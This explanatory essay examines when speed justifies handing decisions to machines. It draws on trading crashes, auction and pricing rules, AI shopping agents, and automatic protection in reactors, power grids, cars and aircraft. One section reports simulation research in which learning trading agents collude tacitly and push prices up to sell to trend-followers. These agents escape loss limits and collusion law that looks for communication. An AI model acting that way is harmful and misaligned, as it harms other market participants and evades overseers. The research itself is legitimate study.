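On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly traced the worst of the fall to a fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

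High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had made a sale at least as large once in the year before the crash, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

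The fund company let a program set the pace of the sale because that was a convenient way to get through a large order, not because it was competing on speed. It could have set a minimum price without losing anything to a faster rival. The speed of the other firms then made its poor instruction to the program much more dangerous.

Most of the safeguards either didn't operate or made things worse. The market-wide circuit breaker wasn't triggered because it required a fall of at least 10%. Many trading firms had systems that stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, which protected the firms but removed buyers from the market when more were needed. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A five-second pause in futures trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did help, and futures prices began to recover after it. The pause was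 too short for people to confer, but it interrupted the programs and gave new buyers time to arrive.

Regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7%. People still disagree about how much the fund company's sale mattered. American prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash.

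Headlands Tech counts flash crashes among the feedback loops that fast trading helps to prevent, because quick firms bring prices in different places back into line. But Hall says that high-frequency firms have created self-reinforcing waves of selling. Both can be right at different times. On an ordinary day, a fast firm that buys a cheap contract pushes its price back up, but in May 2010 many fast firms bought contracts only to sell them moments later, or stopped buying.

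Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC found that an employee had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software switched on an old function that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

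Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody treated them as warnings. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function started up on those as well.

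Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million even if someone had found and stopped the fault within five minutes. With a working pre-trade limit, Knight would have lost far less, because the limit wouldn't have needed anyone to understand the fault. SEC rules already required brokers to have such controls, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate ones.

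Without a working limit, the faulty function could do almost anything Knight's computers would allow. The failure involved no clever strategy, and the function didn't exceed any authority that Knight had deliberately given it. A firm that says its program has a narrow scope needs to check that something enforces that scope.

### Why the fastest programs are simple

Hall cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator of firms that trade with their own money. Most used machine learning, but mainly linear and logistic regression, simple methods that give each input a weight and add up the results. The inputs included recent price movements and the balance of offers to buy and sell.

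Speed is a plausible reason. A regression with 20 inputs needs about 20 multiplications. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or piece of a word. A chip performing a million billion operations per second would take at least 350 microseconds, and in practice much longer, because it must also fetch the parameters from memory. Most London races ended well before that. A small neural network on specialised hardware can be far quicker, so speed rules out large models but not all machine learning.

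Hall gives a different explanation. He says firms are cautious about neural networks because the networks are hard to predict, and because the manager who deploys one is responsible if it breaks the rules. A tiny change in prices might flip the network's advice from "buy" to "strong sell", and a person would find it very hard to tell whether the network had made a mistake or found something important.

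The survey doesn't show which reason matters more. The best test would be to look at strategies that hold investments for days, where a few milliseconds make no difference. If firms avoided complex models there too, speed could not be the reason. As Hall understands it, some firms use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to search for new trading signals, then build the signals they find into simpler, more predictable programs. This is consistent with both explanations, because the slow model runs when there is no hurry, people can examine the results, and a fast program applies them.

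### Agents that learn to trade

An ordinary high-frequency program follows a strategy that people gave it. Some researchers are studying trading agents that would have much more freedom, finding their own strategies by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating the profitable ones. Goldstein describes such agents in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, where he summarises two 2025 working papers he wrote with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Both papers are based on simulated markets.

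Their agents use a method called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each trade it updates the estimate. In the standard version of the method, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r is the profit just made, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the best profit the agent expects from there. The number α sets how much weight the new experience gets, and γ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. If α is 0.1 and the new experience suggests 80, an estimate of 50 rises to 53. At first the agent often tries random actions, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

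The first working paper is about collusion. Suppose two traders know that a share is too cheap. If both buy heavily, the price rises at once and neither makes much. If both buy a little at a time, they make more in total, but each is tempted to buy faster than the other. Regulators have generally assumed that human traders would struggle to hold back like this without talking to each other.

The simulated agents learned to collude without communicating. When prices contained little random noise, they learned to trade gently and to respond to a suspicious price movement with a spell of aggressive trading, which made cheating unprofitable. When there was a lot of noise, they reached a similar result because agents that traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck then avoided trading that way, even though it would have been profitable on average. Goldstein and his co-authors call this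 "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, the agents did not end up colluding. When they did collude, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of the agents' information.

In the second working paper, the researchers gave the agents some ability to plan ahead. The agents learned to push a rising price higher than the facts justified and then sell gradually to traders who were following the trend. They again did this without communicating.

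Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible as a guide to real markets, because algorithms don't change their behavior when they are watched, as people in experiments may. But the simulated market may still be a poor guide, since real markets have many more kinds of trader and may change before an agent has had enough practice to learn a strategy like this. Goldstein also notes that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check whether real trading agents collude.

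A firm would give these agents freedom because they might find profitable strategies that its staff would not have thought of, not because they are fast. The agents in the first paper made more money by holding back, and none of the results depends on trading within microseconds. Someone would often have time to approve an agent's larger trades, but might not be able to tell what the trades were for.

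Limits on position size or losses would also be less useful against colluding agents. Such limits would have stopped Knight's faulty server, but colluding agents trade less than competing ones and make steady profits, so they might never reach them. Hall recommends testing agents together in simulated markets before release, training them on the regulators' rules, and keeping loss limits and a kill switch. Goldstein thinks the law may also have to change, since regulators have traditionally looked for evidence that traders communicated or intended to collude, and these agents did neither.

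## How market rules set the value of being first

High-frequency traders race because exchanges process messages in the order they arrive. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose frequent batch auctions instead, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them all together. Programs would still do the trading, but a lead of a microsecond would almost never matter.

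### Two traders, a microsecond apart

Suppose again that a market maker in London is offering 1,000 shares at 500p when the price elsewhere jumps to 502p. Ann and Ben both send orders to buy, and Ann's arrives one microsecond before Ben's. In continuous trading, Ann buys all 1,000 shares and makes about £20, and Ben gets nothing.

In a batch auction, both orders wait until the interval ends. The exchange then compares all the offers to buy and sell, finds a price at which the quantities match, and uses that price for every trade. It ignores which order arrived first within the interval. If Ann bids 500p, Ben can take the shares by bidding 500.5p, so Ann has a reason to bid 501p, and so on until the price is close to 502p. Ann and Ben now get the same result, a profit of about zero. The market maker loses almost nothing, and could have cancelled its offer at any time before the interval ended.

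Ann's lead still helps if the interval happens to end between the two arrivals, so that her order gets into the auction and Ben's misses it. If her lead is δ and the interval is τ, the chance of that is

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} = \frac{1 \text{ microsecond}}{100{,}000 \text{ microseconds}}$$

or one in 100,000. Even then, she would have to outbid any other trader as fast as she is. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, also mentions intervals of a hundredth of a second, which would raise the chance to one in 10,000.

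Batches of this length remove most of the reason to buy faster equipment, but a person would still react too slowly to bid in time for the auction. An interval of several minutes might let people return to this kind of trading, but investors would then have to wait minutes to buy or sell anything.

According to the slides, opportunities for this kind of profit did not shrink as firms became faster, which suggests that the race will not end by itself. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. But exchanges may have little reason to adopt batching, because they would lose some of their income if speed became worthless. *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a16z crypto's introduction to a talk by Budish,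 explains that modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not from trading fees.

Some exchanges have made a smaller change by adding a speed bump, a short deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming messages through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to Ann, Ben and the market maker doesn't change the order in which their messages arrive. IEX's delay helps only because the exchange's own computers can use the time to reprice certain orders pegged to prices elsewhere. Other exchanges delay orders to trade but not cancellations, which gives market makers a head start. This protects them from trading at stale prices, but it also lets them advertise good prices and withdraw them when somebody tries to trade.

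Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020. The pandemic was causing large swings in share prices worldwide that month, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

### Selling a head start of 200 milliseconds

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, offers a better comparison, because similar networks did not change their rules at the same time. A single computer puts Arbitrum's transactions in order of arrival. Since 17 April 2025, Arbitrum has auctioned an express lane under a scheme called Timeboost. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and for the next 60 seconds its transactions go straight through while everyone else's wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

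*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025), since extended with data to 13 April 2026, analysed 494,608 of these auctions. Arbitrum earned about $7.1 million from them, or roughly $14 per auction. Buyers mostly used the express lane to profit from price differences between ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges and exchanges that run on the blockchain. The average price of a minute had been between $10 and $30, but fell to $5.65 in late February 2026. At that price, a year of use would cost about $3 million.

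The fall doesn't show that the head start became less valuable, because few firms were competing for it. Auctions attracted only 2.43 bids on average, and the winning bid averaged almost two and a half times what the winner paid. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. Two of them, Selini Capital and Wintermute, then began buying access from the third, Kairos, which charges per transaction. Once its main bidders were sharing the lane, Arbitrum collected less of what the lane was worth.

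About ten times a second, Kairos's standard service collects its customers' transactions and ranks them by how much they offer to pay. This is close to a frequent batch auction, but Kairos is a reseller and runs it inside a lane that exists to give some traders a head start.

The evidence on whether Timeboost reduced wasteful racing is mixed. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) compares Arbitrum with other blockchains and finds that repeated transactions fell after the change, while Arbitrum's revenue rose. But Messias and Ferreira Torres find that the share of all transactions that failed fell only from 13.83% to 12.61%, and that about 30% of express-lane transactions failed. They conclude that much of the waste moved to the express lane. A trader with a head start can still find the opportunity gone, or taken by another of Kairos's customers.

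Timeboost created a new decision, how much to bid for the next minute, but didn't return any decisions to people. Kairos uses a statistical model to estimate what that minute will be worth.

### Bidding in the last seconds

On eBay, bidding last can be worth more than bidding first. Around 2000, eBay auctions ended at a fixed time. Bidders entered the most they would pay, and eBay bid for them, only as high as needed to stay ahead. The company advised people to enter their true maximum early and leave it, but many waited until the last seconds to bid, a practice called sniping.

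Suppose Carol would pay up to $100 for a lamp but has entered only $40, planning to go higher if someone outbids her. David would pay $60. If he enters $60 on Monday, Carol has time to raise her bid and wins. If he enters it five seconds before the auction ends, she has no time to respond, and he gets the lamp for just over $40.

Amazon also ran auctions then, but extended them until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Carol would have had time to respond, so David would have gained nothing by waiting. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions of computers and antiques on each site. For Amazon, they timed each bid relative to when the auction would have ended if that bid and all later ones had not been made.

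| Last bid arrived within | eBay, of 240 auctions | Amazon, of 240 auctions |
|---|---|---|
| one hour of the end | 163 | 54 |
| ten minutes | 132 | 28 |
| one minute | 89 | 1 |
| ten seconds | 29 | 0 |

More experienced bidders bid later on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests they had learned what timing worked best under each site's rules. Late bids on eBay were also more common for antiques than for computers. An expert who bids early on an antique reveals to other bidders that it is valuable.

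The two sites might have differed because they attracted different kinds of people. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) tested this with controlled experiments in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* and found that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

Sniping software already existed when Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute. About a fifth replied. More than 90% of those who replied never used such software, although 86% had at least once started a bid and found the auction closed before it arrived. Those who did use it delegated very little, since they chose the item and the maximum price themselves, and even that much delegation would have been pointless on Amazon.

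### Shops that change their prices every hour

An ordinary retailer may gain by changing its prices faster than its rivals, even though no exchange decides whose message came first. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers changed prices at any hour, one changed them once a day, and two once a week, early on Sunday. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual. They were probably using programs that tracked their rivals' prices.

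The retailer that repriced daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30% more. Brown and MacKay argue that fast repricing can raise everyone's prices rather than start a price war.

An invented example shows how. Two shops sell the same medicine, which costs them nothing to supply. Each sells

$$q = 12 - p + 0.8r$$

packets a day, where p is its own price in dollars and r is its rival's. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges $10 and earns $100 a day. Now suppose one shop can change its price only on Sundays, while the other has a program that immediately responds with whatever price earns it the most. The slow shop knows that the program will follow any price cut, so a cut would win it few customers. Its best choice is to raise its price to $12.35. The program responds with $10.94. The slow shop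 now earns about $104 and the fast one about $120, and customers pay more at both.

In the race between stock traders, every firm would pay to catch up with the leader. But the slow shop's earnings would fall from $104 to $100 if it caught up and both shops again set prices at the same time. In Brown and MacKay's model, each firm does better by being faster or slower than its rivals than by matching their speed, so firms settle at different speeds.

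They fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and compared the result with a market in which everyone set prices simultaneously. In the fitted model, average prices were 5% higher, profits were 10% higher, and consumer surplus (the most customers would have paid minus what they did pay) was 4% lower. These simulated figures depend on assumptions about how shoppers switch between retailers. Other differences between the retailers, such as shoppers' loyalty to a familiar pharmacy, may also explain part of the 30% price gap.

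In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay find that one fast firm with a lasting pricing rule can raise prices on its own, even against a rival that thinks only about the present. Customers can be worse off than if the firms had fully colluded.

Retailers don't need to change prices within milliseconds. They use pricing programs partly because they sell thousands of products, too many for staff to reprice regularly. They also use them to commit to a pricing rule. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a program that quickly undercuts a rival's price by $3, whatever that price is. The rival has to take the threat seriously because nobody reconsiders the rule each time. If a manager approved every price, the manager might make an exception, and the rival might count on it. So a firm can gain by removing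 human approval even when there is plenty of time for it.

Such a rule still needs limits. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon whose programs each set a price based on the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until a book about flies cost nearly $24 million. A maximum price in either program would have stopped this.

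### Shopping agents that take the first offer

If customers also use AI agents, those agents may start to reward speed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, partly to study this. Each customer's AI agent received a request for a restaurant with certain dishes and features, such as flautas and live music. The agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one. A second version used building contractors instead of restaurants. The market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, all synthetic, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

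Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the mildest case was well below that. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Even then, a contractor that moved from third to first would be about 4.5 times as likely to get the job.

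The agents may have had a good reason to take the first offer. In a related test, the researchers showed agents three identical businesses in different positions in the search results, and the leading models chose among them almost evenly. If the proposals in the timing test were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent accepted the first one. An agent with an acceptable offer also doesn't know whether a better one is coming.

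But other results suggest that customers might lose out. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and accept their early offers.

The closest later test is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each in two different orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to hotel features such as price and review scores. But the models saw all their options at once, so the test measured the effect of list position, not arrival time. *Magentic Marketplace* had also found that position mattered little to the leading models. Together, these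 results suggest that good models can compare offers side by side, and that the problem arises when they decide before the rest arrive. This isn't settled, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards early items among AI shoppers.

The obvious remedy is to collect offers before comparing them, as Cramton and colleagues proposed for stock exchanges. A shopping agent could wait for a minute, or until a set number of offers had arrived. A minute's wait matters very little to someone ordering dinner, and an agent helping someone choose a builder could wait a week. If the agent waited a minute, a business that replied in one second would have no advantage over one that replied in fifty.

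Without such a rule, shopping agents could well create speed races where none existed. A builder who answers enquiries in the evening would lose jobs to a firm whose agent sends a quote within seconds. She would have a reason to let an agent make binding offers without asking her, even though neither she nor the customer is in a hurry. Firms might also choose smaller, quicker models that write worse quotes, much as trading firms keep their fastest programs simple. Bansal and colleagues warn of an "arms race for response speed", but their market was static and nobody in it could learn or invest in speed, so they observed only the incentive for a race. They also used models from 2025 or earlier.

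The company that runs the marketplace may not want to remove the incentive to be first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that AI agents' biases are more uniform than people's, and that platforms control the order in which agents see products. A platform that sells the top places to the highest bidders profits from agents' preference for the first products they see, even if nobody at the company knows about the bias. It could charge for fast replies in the same way, as stock exchanges charge for fast connections. Customers are therefore more likely to get agents that wait if the agents' makers don't earn money from the sellers.

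Agents that wait would not help with goods that are truly scarce. If a concert has 5,000 seats and the seller serves buyers in order of arrival, an agent that pauses to compare will miss out, and fans will have good reason to let their agents buy without asking them first. The seller could remove the advantage of being first by accepting requests for a day and drawing the winners at random.

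## Automatic protection in reactors, power grids, vehicles and medical devices

An exchange can change its rules so that a microsecond stops mattering, but nobody can do that for a heart that has stopped pumping. In some emergencies physics or biology sets the deadline, and it stays the same however fast anyone else's machines become. (Missile defence has a physical deadline too, but an opponent can shorten it by building a faster missile.)

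People handed many of these decisions to machines long ago, and mostly to simple ones. The times in this table are rough.

| System | Time available | Trigger | What the machine may do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | seconds, in the fastest accidents | power, pressure, coolant flow or another reading passes a limit | insert the control rods, start emergency cooling | the limits, later cooling, when to restart |
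| Grid relay | a fraction of a second | abnormal current or voltage | disconnect a line, transformer or generator | the settings, usually when to reconnect |
| Emergency braking | one or two seconds | a likely collision, and a driver who isn't braking enough | brake | the rest of the driving |
| Implanted defibrillator | a few minutes | a dangerously fast heart rhythm | pace or shock the heart | whether to implant it, its settings, when to turn it off |

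### Shutting down a reactor

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind, electromagnets hold a set of neutron-absorbing rods above the core. When the protection system cuts the current, the rods drop in under their own weight within two or three seconds and stop the chain reaction. They also drop if the power fails.

Reactor protection systems often have four sets of sensors and shut the reactor down when any two agree. If each set has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, the chance of a false shutdown is about one in 1,700, and the chance of the whole system missing an emergency is about one in 250,000. These figures assume that the sets fail independently, which they won't if they share a design flaw.

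A false shutdown of a reactor is expensive but rarely dangerous. If electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.2 million in revenue for each day it is shut down. Engineers can therefore choose cautious limits and accept some unnecessary shutdowns. That would be much harder if stopping were dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight.

Britain's nuclear regulator expects protection to start automatically for faults that develop within about 30 minutes. An operator can press a button in far less time than that, but may need much longer to work out what has gone wrong. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds of the first fault. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators had time to act, but didn't understand the situation well enough to act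 correctly. They misread the water level and cut back the flow from the pumps, and about half the core melted.

### Disconnecting a power line

When a tree touches a power line and causes a short circuit, a nearby generator may suddenly be unable to deliver its power. Steam or water keeps pushing its turbine, so the generator speeds up and its rotor moves ahead of the others on the grid. If it gets too far ahead, it can't fall back into step. In the simplest case, where the generator delivers nothing during the fault, the time available is

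$$t_c=\sqrt{\frac{4H(\delta_c-\delta_0)}{\omega P}}$$

Here δ₀ is the rotor's normal lead angle, and δ_c is the largest lead angle from which it can recover. P is the generator's output before the fault, as a fraction of its maximum. H is the generator's inertia, expressed as the number of seconds the energy in its spinning parts could supply full output. On a European grid, ω is about 314 radians per second. If H is 4 seconds, P is 0.8, and the angle can grow from 30 to 80 degrees, the generator falls out of step after about 0.24 seconds.

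When a power line fails, a protective relay, which monitors current and voltage, can detect the fault in about 0.02 seconds, and a circuit breaker then takes another 0.04 to 0.06 seconds to disconnect the line. A person could not respond that quickly, because they would have to find out which line had failed as well as react. Engineers choose the settings months or years earlier, and control room staff usually decide when to bring equipment back into service.

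### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate and published the panel's final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attributes the collapse to several interacting causes, most of them related to voltage control.

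Operators can lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors. The coils absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. In Spain, operators switched the coils by hand.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid's frequency and voltage began to swing, so operators reduced exports and connected extra lines. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage. According to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), operators disconnected eight coils between 12:04 and 12:24 because the voltage had dipped, and connected five between 12:26 and 12:28 as it rose again. They also looked for a power station in the south to help control the voltage, but the quickest needed an hour and a half to start, and they scheduled it for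 14:00.

The voltage rose steeply from 12:32, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected within about 20 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further and led other generators to disconnect.

| Part of the event | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Quickest suitable power station to start | 90 minutes |
| Operators connect five coils | about 2 minutes |
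| Voltage begins its steep rise, until the Granada disconnection | 57 seconds |
| Granada disconnection, until Iberia starts to fall out of step with Europe | about 22 seconds |
| Frequency falls through all six thresholds for cutting off customers | 1.4 seconds |

About 58% of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32, and ENTSO-E's panel found that operators couldn't connect the rest in time. If they had started at once, they might have connected one or two more before the Granada disconnection. But they had little reason to hurry at first. The Spanish government describes one substation where the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in those 57 seconds, still below Spain's limit of 435. pv magazine reports that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

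The automatic systems acted fast enough, but some made the blackout worse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that some generators disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand, or disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage peak to pass. This protected their own equipment but made the problem worse for the remaining generators. Trading firms did something similar in the 2010 flash crash, when they protected themselves by stopping trading while the market needed buyers.

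Other relays cut off customers as the frequency fell, as designed. They were meant for a shortage of generation, when reducing demand helps. But this failure had started with high voltage, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines lightly loaded. Automatic disconnection worked well on the French border, though, and kept the power on in the rest of Europe.

The panel wants grid operators to switch the coils automatically. This would delegate very little, since the controller would only connect or disconnect a coil according to the voltage. Automatic switching alone might not have prevented the cascade. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have done so. The panel also wants Spain to keep the voltage below 420 kilovolts, which would leave a wider margin before generators disconnect. People can make both of these changes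 without hurrying.

Fast protection also needs enough capacity to prevent a collapse. When part of the Czech grid became isolated in July 2025, relays automatically cut off customers, but the gap between supply and demand was too large and that part of the grid collapsed immediately, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

### Waiting before a shock

An implanted defibrillator treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The patient passes out within seconds, and without a shock the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute. The device measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for long enough, the device may try a short burst of rapid pacing, or charge for several seconds and give a shock.

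An implanted defibrillator is valuable mostly because it is always with the patient, and much less because it reacts faster than a person. A bystander with a portable defibrillator could react quickly enough to save many of the same patients, but someone would have to stay next to them at all times.

Reacting too soon can do harm, because some fast rhythms are harmless and others stop without treatment. In a trial published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues gave 1,500 patients defibrillators with one of three settings. The usual setting started treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute. Another delayed treatment for 60 seconds at those rates, and the third treated only rates of 200 or more. Both alternatives reduced the risk of unnecessary treatment by more than three quarters. Deaths fell by about half with the higher threshold. They also fell with the longer delay, but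 that difference could have been due to chance.

Doctors choose these settings with plenty of time to think. A dying patient can also ask a doctor to turn the shocks off.

### Fast reactions and constant attention

Cars make it easier to separate the advantage of fast reactions from that of constant attention. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road might need 12 metres to stop once it starts braking. An alert driver might take one second to start braking and a computer 0.2 seconds. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds before noticing the danger would take three seconds.

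| Who brakes | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 metres | 15 metres |
| Alert driver | 14 metres | 26 metres |
| Driver looking at a phone | 42 metres | 54 metres |

If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the alert driver stops in time, and the computer's faster reaction only widens the margin. If it appears 20 metres ahead, only the computer can stop in time. The benefit of automatic braking therefore depends on how many crashes happen too quickly for an alert driver to stop and how many happen because nobody was looking.

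Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to detect an obstacle, usually warns the driver, and brakes if a crash is close. The driver can normally override it by steering or accelerating. The largest study of its effects covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). PARTS, a partnership of car makers and American road safety officials, ran the study and found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among vehicles with the system (PARTS, 2025). The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

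Warnings without automatic braking cut these crashes by only 13%, according to *The numbers don't lie*, a summary of the study on the car website CarExplore. A warning helps distracted drivers notice the danger but doesn't make them brake any faster once they have noticed it, so the difference suggests that braking without waiting for the driver matters a great deal. But part of the difference may have other causes, because some drivers ignore warnings or switch them off, and cars that only have warnings may be older or have worse sensors.

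Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its system more directly with NIEON, a computer model of a driver who reacts at human speed but, unlike any real driver, is never tired, drunk or distracted (Waymo, 2022). Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's system or NIEON had been responding to the danger. In the simulations, Waymo's system prevented 12 of 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

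So human reflexes combined with constant attention were enough to prevent nearly as many crashes. Waymo's system may have prevented two more because of quicker reactions, better steering or a wider view. However, there were only 16 cases, and Waymo was testing its own product. NIEON also took over only once the danger had appeared, so it started with the speed and road position that Waymo's system had chosen. Some of its ten successes may have come from that careful driving beforehand. Waymo (2026) has since announced ReD, a more realistic model of a careful human driver, developed with TU Delft in the Netherlands.

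Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The figures cover more than 270 million miles on real roads up to the end of June 2026 and count crashes regardless of fault. They imply about 185 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000. But the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the figures combine the effects of fast reactions, constant attention, obeying speed limits and never drinking.

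Data on pedestrian crashes suggest that a fast emergency brake has limited value by itself. PARTS found that systems designed to brake for pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles reduced such crashes by only 9%. Quartz, writing about Waymo's data up to March, reported a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies covered different roads and counted different crashes. But unlike a brake that acts only in an emergency, a system that drives the whole way can slow down beside a row of parked cars in case a child runs out.

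### Why a driverless car needs more authority

Emergency braking can have a narrow scope because a person is already driving. If the car is steering while the person reads a book, the person needs time to take back control.

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of people taking back control from automated cars. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but most of the experiments put people under time pressure. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people who could take over without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues had found in 2014 that, after taking the wheel, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

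At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40. It must handle whatever happens over that distance, including roadworks, a burst tyre or a lorry changing lanes. International rules for cars that let the driver look away from the road normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins an emergency stop. During those ten seconds, the car needs almost the full authority of a driver. The hardest moments also leave the least time to hand control back to a person.

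A car with nobody in the driver's seat must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Waymo's cars decide when to brake, change lanes or let somebody cross, which is much more than an automatic emergency brake controls. People still choose the destination and the area in which the cars may operate.

Speed explains only part of that breadth. An attentive person can drive a taxi well at human speed, and millions do. A company removes the driver largely to save a wage and to avoid the lapses of tired or distracted driving. It then can't rely on a driver in emergencies.

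### Two narrow systems in aircraft

Automatic protection needs to do less in a fighter jet because a pilot is already at the controls. The American F-16's ground-collision system, which entered service in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up hard. The pilot can override it and gets control back as soon as the danger has passed.

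The system's designers made it act only at almost the last moment, when a capable pilot would already have pulled up. That leaves no time to ask for approval, because an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 130 metres of height every second. The designers chose to have it act this late because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up early would ruin their manoeuvres, and they would probably switch it off.

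The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft went into a dive. The system pulled it out while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. Faster reflexes would not have helped the student, because he was unconscious. Like the defibrillator, the system had to act quickly, and it had to do so while the person it protected was incapacitated.

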